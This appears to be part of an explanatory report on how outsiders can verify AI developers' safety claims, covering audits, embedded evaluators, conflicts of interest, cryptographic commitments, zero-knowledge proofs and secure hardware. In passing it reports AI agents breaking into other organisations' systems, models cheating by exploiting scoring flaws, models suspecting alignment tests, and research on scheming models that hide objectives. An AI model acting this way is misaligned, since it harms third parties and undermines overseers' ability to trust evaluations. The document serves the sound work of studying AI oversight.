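A reviewer's approval is good evidence of safety only if the reviewer would probably have objected to an unsafe system. For the objection to reach the public, the reviewer has to see the evidence of the problem, understand it, be willing to report it and be able to publish. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones did, and the public hears a favourable verdict whenever one fails. The public hears a warning about an unsafe system only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the reviewer approves 90% of safe systems, its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (0.9/0.59). This is slightly weaker evidence than the developer's own word gave the hospital manager in the earlier example.

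If each step has a 95% chance, the ratio rises to about 4.9. But one weak step is enough to spoil a review. If the company keeps the crucial evidence from the reviewer 80% of the time, the ratio can't exceed about 1.1, however skilled and honest the reviewer is.

A credible review therefore has to meet several conditions:

- The reviewer chooses what to examine, so that the company can't steer it away from a weak point.
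- The reviewer can detect omissions, for example by interviewing staff or comparing a report with the raw logs.
- The reviewer has the skill and time to interpret what it finds.
- The reviewer loses nothing by reaching an adverse verdict.
- The reviewer can publish its verdict without letting the company edit it.
- The reviewer can say whether any redactions mattered to the verdict.

A statement about redactions lets readers see how much of the verdict they are taking on trust, though it doesn't make a warning more likely. METR has made such statements in its reviews.

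Almost every reviewer loses something by giving an adverse verdict. Some may also gain, because alarming findings attract attention and donations. Readers can allow for a known bias in either direction. If a reviewer usually finds fault, its criticism is weak evidence, but its approval is strong evidence. If a reviewer depends on the company's goodwill, its criticism deserves more attention than its approval.

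### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for reviews of this kind. They want independent experts with secure access to private information to verify the safety and security claims of companies that develop the most capable AI systems. They don't think publication can replace these reviews, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

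Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out that the company deceived it about anything important. Brundage and colleagues think current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and they recommend the next one as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two not yet feasible. If they are right, no verdict on an AI developer today can exclude serious deception by the company.

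Stating an audit's level, which describes how thorough it was, would help readers judge how much the verdict is worth. It could also mislead readers who take it as a safety rating, because a thorough audit might conclude that a system is dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Anthropic's February analysis of the weapons risk left out platforms on which its filters weren't running. An auditor might have discovered this by examining how the company used the model, but not by testing the model alone. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold and to expire when those conditions change, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or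 weeks.

To keep auditors independent, they recommend disclosing financial relationships, using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. A company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could take away an auditor's accreditation. This adds another step to the regress, but the step is useful because such a body could compare many audits and notice an auditor that never found anything wrong.

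Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper. All three organizations assess AI models and might get more work if companies adopted the proposal. Readers can see this interest and evaluate the paper's arguments for themselves.

Apollo Research, which specialises in studying scheming by AI models, argues that tests of a finished model won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming. It wants third parties to study the model's training, or else verify the developer's claims about it. The training evidence would include intermediate versions of the model, the behaviour that the developer rewarded and how the developer responded to warning signs. This could help expose a model that has learned to hide an objective, because earlier versions may have been worse at hiding it.

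### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, both companies promised to bring in embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors whose access to an AI developer's systems and staff is close to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" too.

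Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they can tell the public.

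Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture gives the evaluator broad access but weak independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. When NPR asked about this conflict, Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't address it, and Anthropic didn't respond. Anthropic has acknowledged that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding aren't settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would fund their own work.

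OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors with considerably different tasks: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls over them or their successors. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desirable results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't mainly a check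 on OpenAI's claims.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of its terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They will see many transcripts, some safety case documents and the unedited written reasoning of a few models, but Transluce says this access is not "employee-like". Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

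| Condition | Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses what to examine | Auditor picks its methods and can change the scope | Four agreed questions, for agreed models and periods | Selected tests and models; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Can detect omissions | Interviews and records from across the company | Training records, and interviews with staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Many transcripts from earlier training and tests |
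| Loses nothing by an adverse verdict | Disclosed finances and waiting periods | Excludes staff with a financial interest in OpenAI | Takes no payment, but hopes for a larger assessment in 2027 |
| Publishes unedited | Company corrects only factual errors, though the public version may have redactions | Writes its own conclusions, but OpenAI may request redactions | Controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions |
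| Says whether redactions mattered | Report has to explain its scope and reasoning | Yes | Yes |

### Who controls the access

Many AI safety researchers objected that OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

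Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides which of them to authorise. If other employees approach Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem privately would have a good reason to keep quiet.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says the company skipped an important test. The rule protects OpenAI if she is mistaken, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation if she is right. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but might not learn what.

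Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves members of the research teams in many cases and sets different terms for each organisation. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Transluce says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for screening people who will see a company's secrets, but when a company rejects a candidate, an outsider can't tell whether it applied them honestly.

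In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't authorised. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but a reviewer who has agreed its questions with the company is better placed to confirm the company's claims than to find problems the company has overlooked. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment.

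Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and chose credible partners, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI instead said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord.

Some restrictions on publication matter more than others. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, since unfavourable information is often commercially sensitive too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also reserved time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable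 for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, and does little harm if it has a fixed limit.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results about models that OpenAI uses only internally is more serious, because outsiders can't test those models and because internal agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, so people with authority over the company will see the results. The public will have to rely on the committee to act on them.

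Evaluators need some privacy too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without it, people can't fully trust either an evaluator's independence or its results. For example, a developer that sees an evaluator's questions could train its model to answer them well without making the model safer in other respects. Transluce can use some of its own tests at OpenAI, but it will work on OpenAI's devices and may struggle to keep those tests private.

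### AEF-1 and the wish to be invited back

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a standard for evaluations called AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions and includes a checklist on which evaluators disclose their access, independence and any conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily, and Transluce will use it to report on its work at OpenAI.

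A pre-release assessment of OpenAI's Astra model by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, shows what readers can learn from the checklist. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five, reduced the scope of its work, and then got four. A reader who knows this will put less weight on a reassuring result, even if every score is correct. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

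*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 is weaker on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who reviews his sister's company with money from their father's charity. During the review, the sister offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary. The evaluator gives the company a favourable verdict, partly because he fears it won't invite him back otherwise. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

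Evaluators filling in the checklist state whether they "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who have just left the company, recently advised it or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman reports that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn was talking to Anthropic about a job, and that METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question.

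His source for this is METR's own disclosures, which partly answers the objection. AEF-1 also has a general clause requiring evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, so a candid evaluator can report a job offer even if no question covers it. But a general clause is easy to overlook or interpret narrowly, and adding a question about recent and prospective jobs would take almost no effort.

Disclosing a financial tie doesn't remove the temptation to let it influence a verdict. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, under which a guideline panel member with a tie to a relevant company, including a competitor, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. AEF-1 forbids a company from controlling its own evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which received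 investment from Anthropic in 2025 and now assesses OpenAI, though he doesn't claim that Anthropic controls it. Apollo Research's rules go further than disclosure by barring anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

METR has disclosed some of these pressures. It says that access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. It says it accepts no other compensation from the companies or their employees. It has also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for weighing the skills it needs against possible bias.

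The small number of qualified people limits what such policies can do. NPR quotes an estimate that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies before. A strict ban on past ties might therefore replace biased reviewers with incompetent ones. A ban on negotiating for a job during a review would exclude far fewer people.

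The wish to be invited back is harder to deal with, because it affects even an evaluator with no money or friends at stake. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's cooperation for the next. It has limited the problem by promising to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal requirements for outside evaluation would change this.

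### How financial auditing handles the same conflict

Companies pay their own financial auditors too. Before the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. The law also made a committee of the board of directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, and banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

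An audit can therefore be useful even if the company pays the auditor, as long as someone else supervises the auditor and the auditor can afford to lose the client. Brundage and colleagues model their proposed auditor of auditors on this board, and they also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A strict rule against auditors doing other business with the companies they audit would probably stop Accenture from assessing Anthropic while the two run a joint business group.

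Financial auditors have two advantages that AI evaluators lack. They check accounts against detailed rules, so they can often show that a figure is wrong. Their worst mistakes also tend to be discovered, because a company that hides losses eventually runs short of money. An AI evaluator's mistaken verdict about the risk of a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed for decades.

### What a reviewer can make of its access

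An independent reviewer with full access may still not know what the evidence means. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to ensure that the companies' new commitments produce useful results. Reviewers can draw quite different conclusions from the same records, depending on how carefully they read them.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an example from METR's tests of the model GPT-5.4. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. People who reviewed the model's successes found that some came from cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Excluding those cases reduced the estimate to about six hours.

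Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in situations where a high score might lead the developer to block the model's release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, so it showed little sign of deliberately doing badly. But in 52% of those cases, its written reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Someone who saw only the answers would have been more confident than the evidence justified.

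OpenAI recommends that evaluators state what claim a test can support and how they checked for problems such as cheating, leaked questions and deliberate underperformance. These checks help readers judge a reviewer's competence, and a confidential reviewer can often describe them even if it can't show the results.

Time also limits what reviewers can do with their access. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, and Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers disclosed this, so readers could take it into account. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue in *Emerging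 trends in AI agent evaluation* that such tools need evaluation too, and that people in the field still haven't agreed on what makes an evaluation good.

### What companies do with adverse findings

A reviewer's warning does little for safety if the company ignores it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of companies' responses. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 separate findings about advanced models.

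They then classified 211 of these as adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published policies. Of the 211, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" response, meaning that the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

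The study can't show that the companies did nothing about those 154 findings. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, perhaps to keep attackers from studying the new safeguard, or announce the fix without crediting the outsiders who found the problem. Anthropic's revision of its risk report after METR's questions in 2025 probably wouldn't have counted either, because correcting a document isn't a safeguard.

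Any estimate of how many of the 179 findings companies acted on depends on what share of their responses they document in this way. If the 25 documented responses are half of the total, companies acted on about 50 findings, or 28%. If they are only a fifth, companies acted on about 125, or 70%. We can't tell from the public record which is closer to the truth. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to the risks that outsiders find.

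The researchers also found little evidence that governments had acted. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved a binding measure. The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those that regulators use for food, drugs and transport. A company could start without waiting for a regulator by publishing a short reply to each finding and letting the reviewer confirm that the fix works, even when the details of the fix must stay secret.

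## Can a result be proved without showing the evidence?

Cryptography can sometimes take the place of trust in a developer or a reviewer. A developer can prove certain facts about a secret file, or about a computation on secret data, without revealing either. The main methods are commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware. They verify narrow claims, such as that a model got a stated score, and it is easy to infer more than was proved.

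### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer keep a file private now and show later that it has not been changed. The developer runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can apply the same formula and check that it produces the same string.

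A commitment has to be hiding, meaning nobody can learn the file's contents from its fingerprint, and binding, meaning the developer can't later produce a different file with the same fingerprint. A good hash function makes a commitment binding, because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. Hiding takes more care if the contents are easy to guess. If a developer commits to a test score that is a whole percentage, a reader can compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint, and later reveals the string along with the score.

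Anthropic used commitments in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had found thousands of serious security flaws in other organisations' software. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published 15 fingerprints of flaw reports and working attacks in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

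Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the fingerprints prove nothing about what the files contain and that the files "could be empty". Until Anthropic released the files, readers had only its word that the flaws were real. The fingerprints did make bluffing riskier, since people would notice if the company never produced the files.

Opening a commitment shows that the company had the document when it published the fingerprint, but not that the document is accurate. This hardly matters for a software flaw, because a security expert can try the attack on an old copy of the program. It matters more for a log of safety tests, because the fingerprint would still match if the company had faked the log before committing to it.

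### What Anthropic's ledger shows

Anthropic has since extended the method to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026). By then the company had reported 5,087 flaws, and the software's maintainers had fixed 629 of them. An entry begins as a fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds its severity rating after reporting the flaw, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. The reader can then download the document and check that it matches the fingerprint.

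The document contains the severity ratings as they stood when Anthropic computed the fingerprint. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), if the outside security firm later changes its rating, the public entry shows both ratings. A developer could use the same method for its risk ratings, so that nobody could quietly rewrite an earlier judgment.

The ledger's dates are less reliable than its fingerprints. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. To confirm that a file existed by a certain day, an outsider should therefore rely on a copy of the ledger that someone other than Anthropic saved on that day.

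A public ledger also lets outsiders notice missed deadlines. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity checked the ledger about three weeks after its launch, for a company that sells information about security flaws. He found ten entries that had passed Anthropic's 90-day target without being opened. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so these weren't necessarily breaches. He could also tell that the ledger left out one flaw, but only because Anthropic had already described it publicly. By November, Anthropic had added that flaw and opened dozens more entries.

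Counting the fingerprints of unpublished evidence can mislead too, because several may refer to the same flaw. Anthropic lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, published in 1991, explain one with a colouring puzzle. The puzzle is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines, and the task is to colour every dot red, green or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. This can be very hard for a large puzzle. Suppose that a prover has a solution and wants to convince a checker that one exists without giving it away. They repeat the following steps many times:

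1. The prover randomly swaps the three colours throughout the solution. For example, all the red dots might become blue, the blue ones green and the green ones red.
2. The prover writes each dot's colour on a slip of paper, locks it in a box with the dot's number on it, and gives the checker all the boxes.
3. The checker picks one line at random.
4. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that line.
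5. The checker opens them and rejects the proof if the colours are the same.

If no solution exists, at least one line joins two dots of the same colour, however the prover fills the boxes. In a puzzle with 100 lines, the checker therefore has at least a 1% chance of catching a cheat in each round. The chance that a cheat survives 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Goldreich and colleagues use as many rounds as the square of the number of lines. For this puzzle that is 10,000 rounds, which makes successful cheating practically impossible.

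The checker learns nothing about the solution because each round shows only two different colours, chosen at random. Anyone could make up such a pair without a solution. Without the swapping in the first step, the colours would stay the same, and the checker could piece together the whole solution over many rounds.

On a computer, commitments replace the boxes. Binding stops the prover from changing a colour after hearing which line the checker has picked, and hiding keeps the unopened colours secret. Goldreich and colleagues proved that, if secure encryption exists, the method works for any statement whose evidence a computer could check quickly when given all of it. The prover can convert such a statement into a colouring puzzle that has a solution only if the statement is true. One example is "This program gives a score of 18 on this secret file."

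### Confirming that an object is a warhead

Arms control has a similar problem. If a country agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects it hands over are real warheads, but the country won't let them learn the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical zero-knowledge protocol for this. The inspectors compare each object with a reference warhead by firing high-energy neutrons through both and counting how many come out at different points.

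The neutron counts would reveal the design, because dense parts of a warhead stop more neutrons. So the host country secretly preloads each detector with a count that will bring every total to the same number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 100 to another. The host preloads these detectors with 700 and 900, and after the test both read 1,000. The inspectors see a uniform picture, apart from random variation, and learn only that the object matches. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector reads 1,200 instead of 1,000.

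The host might try to cheat by preloading a set of detectors to suit a fake warhead, so the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object they are testing. With two sets, the doctored one has an even chance of ending up behind the real warhead, where it produces the wrong picture. A host that tried this ten times would have about a one in a thousand chance of never being caught.

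Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated it in a laboratory, using patterns of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. The detectors contained droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics for either side to tamper with. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek and colleagues at MIT used gamma rays instead to tell mock warheads from hoaxes. Neither team tested a real warhead.

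The comparison is useful only if the reference warhead is real, and the protocol can't prove that. Inspectors might choose one at random from a deployed missile, since a country would take a great risk by putting fakes there. They would still rely on an argument about the country's behaviour rather than on the mathematics.

### Proving a model's test score

An AI developer that keeps its model private can publish any test score it likes. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developer can attach a zero-knowledge proof to the score. The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic operations and runs it on the test questions as usual. For each answer, it produces a proof that the answer came from a model with a particular fingerprint. The fingerprint is a commitment to the model's weights (the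 numbers it learned in training), which stay secret. Anyone can check the proofs without contacting the developer.

The fingerprint also lets customers check whether they are getting the model that received the score, since a developer might be tempted to switch to a cheaper one. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge the developer to prove which model produced some of its answers. If the developer used another model for 5% of answers, 100 random challenges would have about a 99.4% chance of exposing the switch. The developer can produce the proofs after answering, so customers needn't wait for them.

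The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, including one that recognises handwritten digits and a small language model modelled on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Later in 2024, Haochen Sun and two colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 runs would take about ten days on one machine.

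That may be manageable for a short multiple-choice test, but tests of AI agents are much longer. zkPyTorch, a system published in 2025, took 150 seconds to prove each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 8 billion weights. At that rate, proving the work of an agent that writes 100,000 tokens would take about 174 days on the same hardware. Developers could shorten the wait by using many machines to prove different tokens at the same time. But the most capable models are probably many times larger, so full proofs of their longest tests are not yet practical.

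Even when a proof is practical, the developer must choose how much to reveal. If it publishes every answer with its proof, outsiders can look for problems that the test wasn't designed to find. South and colleagues use the example of facial recognition, where good overall accuracy can hide much worse results for women and for people with darker skin. If the developer proves only the overall score, outsiders can't look for such problems. For tests about weapons, the developer would also have to hide the questions, and someone trustworthy would need to confirm that the questions were good.

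### Secure hardware

A faster method is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer chip designed so that even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. The chip takes the fingerprints of the program and the data, runs the program, and uses a secret key that belongs to that chip to sign a statement of what it ran and what came out. An outsider can verify the signature with public information from the chip's manufacturer. Because the chip doesn't have to produce a mathematical proof of every step, the test takes little longer than usual.

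*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how rival countries could test each other's models in this way. The chip would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's secrets. An evaluator could keep its questions from the developer, which would prevent the developer from training its model on them. The chip could also confirm that the tested model was the one in use.

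But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can sign false statements. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-funded governments, and the attack may not require a government's resources. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix showed that they could extract such keys from Intel and AMD systems with less than $1,000 of equipment. They needed physical access to the machine, which a developer running a test in its own data centre would have. The parties could instead use a data centre they both trust, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to arrange between countries.

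| Method | What it can establish | What outsiders still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Opened commitment | The file hasn't changed since the company published its fingerprint | That the file was accurate in the first place |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | A model with a certain fingerprint got that score on those questions | That the proof software works and the questions are suitable |
| Secure hardware | A stated program ran on stated data and gave a stated result | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever has physical access to the chip |

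### What a proved score leaves open

If Anthropic had proved that Opus 4.6 scored 18% on hidden side tasks, readers would no longer have to trust the company about the number, but they would still have to judge what it implies about the risk of sabotage. There is no agreed way to compute a rating of "very low" from the score, so a proof could not confirm that rating.

A proof can make a bad test seem more trustworthy. A model could get a perfect score because it had memorised the answers to a public test, or a reassuringly low score because the testers gave it poor instructions, and the proof would be valid in both cases. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify, even with secure chips and certainty about which model is being tested, because the science of testing AI is immature.

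They suggest extending these methods to more complex questions by having both sides agree on an AI system that examines the secret evidence and reports only its verdict. This would keep the evidence secret, but people would have to trust the AI's judgment, and a developer might learn to write files that mislead it. Scher and Thiergart say that such methods depend on favourable developments in AI.

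### Committing to the test plan

A proved score also doesn't show how many other tests the developer ran. The developer could publish its most reassuring result with a valid proof and leave out the rest.

A developer can make it harder to leave out results unnoticed by committing to its test plan before testing starts. For each test, it writes down the questions, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the result that would change its conclusion, then publishes a separate cryptographic fingerprint of that plan. Readers then know how many results to expect, and the developer can reveal some plans while keeping dangerous questions secret. If it publishes ten fingerprints and three results, readers can see that seven results are missing.

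The developer could still try many tests in private and commit only to the ones its model passes. An outside body can prevent much of this by choosing the questions after the developer has committed to a model. For instance, the developer might commit to its model's fingerprint and a pool of 10,000 questions, from which a public lottery could then draw 500. The developer could prepare its model for the whole pool, but it couldn't pick the 500 questions on which the model did best. Someone independent would still have to check that the pool covered the real dangers.

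Plans also change for good reasons, such as a faulty test, so developers need a way to withdraw an entry. Anthropic's ledger keeps the fingerprint of a withdrawn flaw, but if the company withdraws the entry before revealing the details, the public sees only the fingerprint and the date. Under the same rule, a developer could hide a bad safety test result, so it should have to publish a reason for each withdrawal and show the withdrawn test, with any results, to a reviewer.

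## Should such claims be accepted, rejected or discounted?

Reviews and cryptographic proofs can strengthen the evidence for a safety claim, but someone still has to decide whether to act on the claim. A hospital manager may have to choose an AI system without knowing for certain that it is safe. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and much of the debate about it concerns who should weigh the consequences of a mistake.

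### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid weighing how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough given the consequences of being wrong. People should demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the wartime atomic bomb project had wanted to be that the first explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

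In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose that tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to vaccinate a child. A scientist who declares the batch acceptable can't serve both, and applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey thought that the scientist should report the probability and let each of them decide.

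Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about a probability, but he conceded that the difficulties with his view might be fatal to it.

Jeffrey's argument is a good criticism of verdicts such as "safe enough". A hospital that uses an AI system to schedule appointments needs less confidence in it than one that uses it to set drug doses. If the developer publishes only a verdict, it has made one decision for both hospitals, and neither can tell from it whether the evidence is good enough for its own use.

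However, a probability can also depend on hidden judgments about which mistakes matter. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointed out that researchers risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her example was experiments testing whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in animals. Suppose 5 of 50 untreated rats develop cancer, and 11 of 50 rats given the chemical do. If the chemical were harmless, a gap at least this large would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time, depending on the statistical test. A laboratory that requires a figure below 5% will report no significant effect, while one that requires only a figure below 10% will report a danger. The stricter standard misses more real dangers but raises fewer false alarms. Only a better experiment, such as one with more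 rats, can reduce both kinds of error.

AI testers make similar choices when they decide how many attempts a model gets and what counts as a success. Anthropic made such a choice when it counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A customer can't correct for these choices without seeing them. The developer may also worry more about false alarms, which delay its product, than about missed dangers, which may harm other people. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works only if the developer publishes how it reached its figure, which it can often do without releasing the sensitive evidence.

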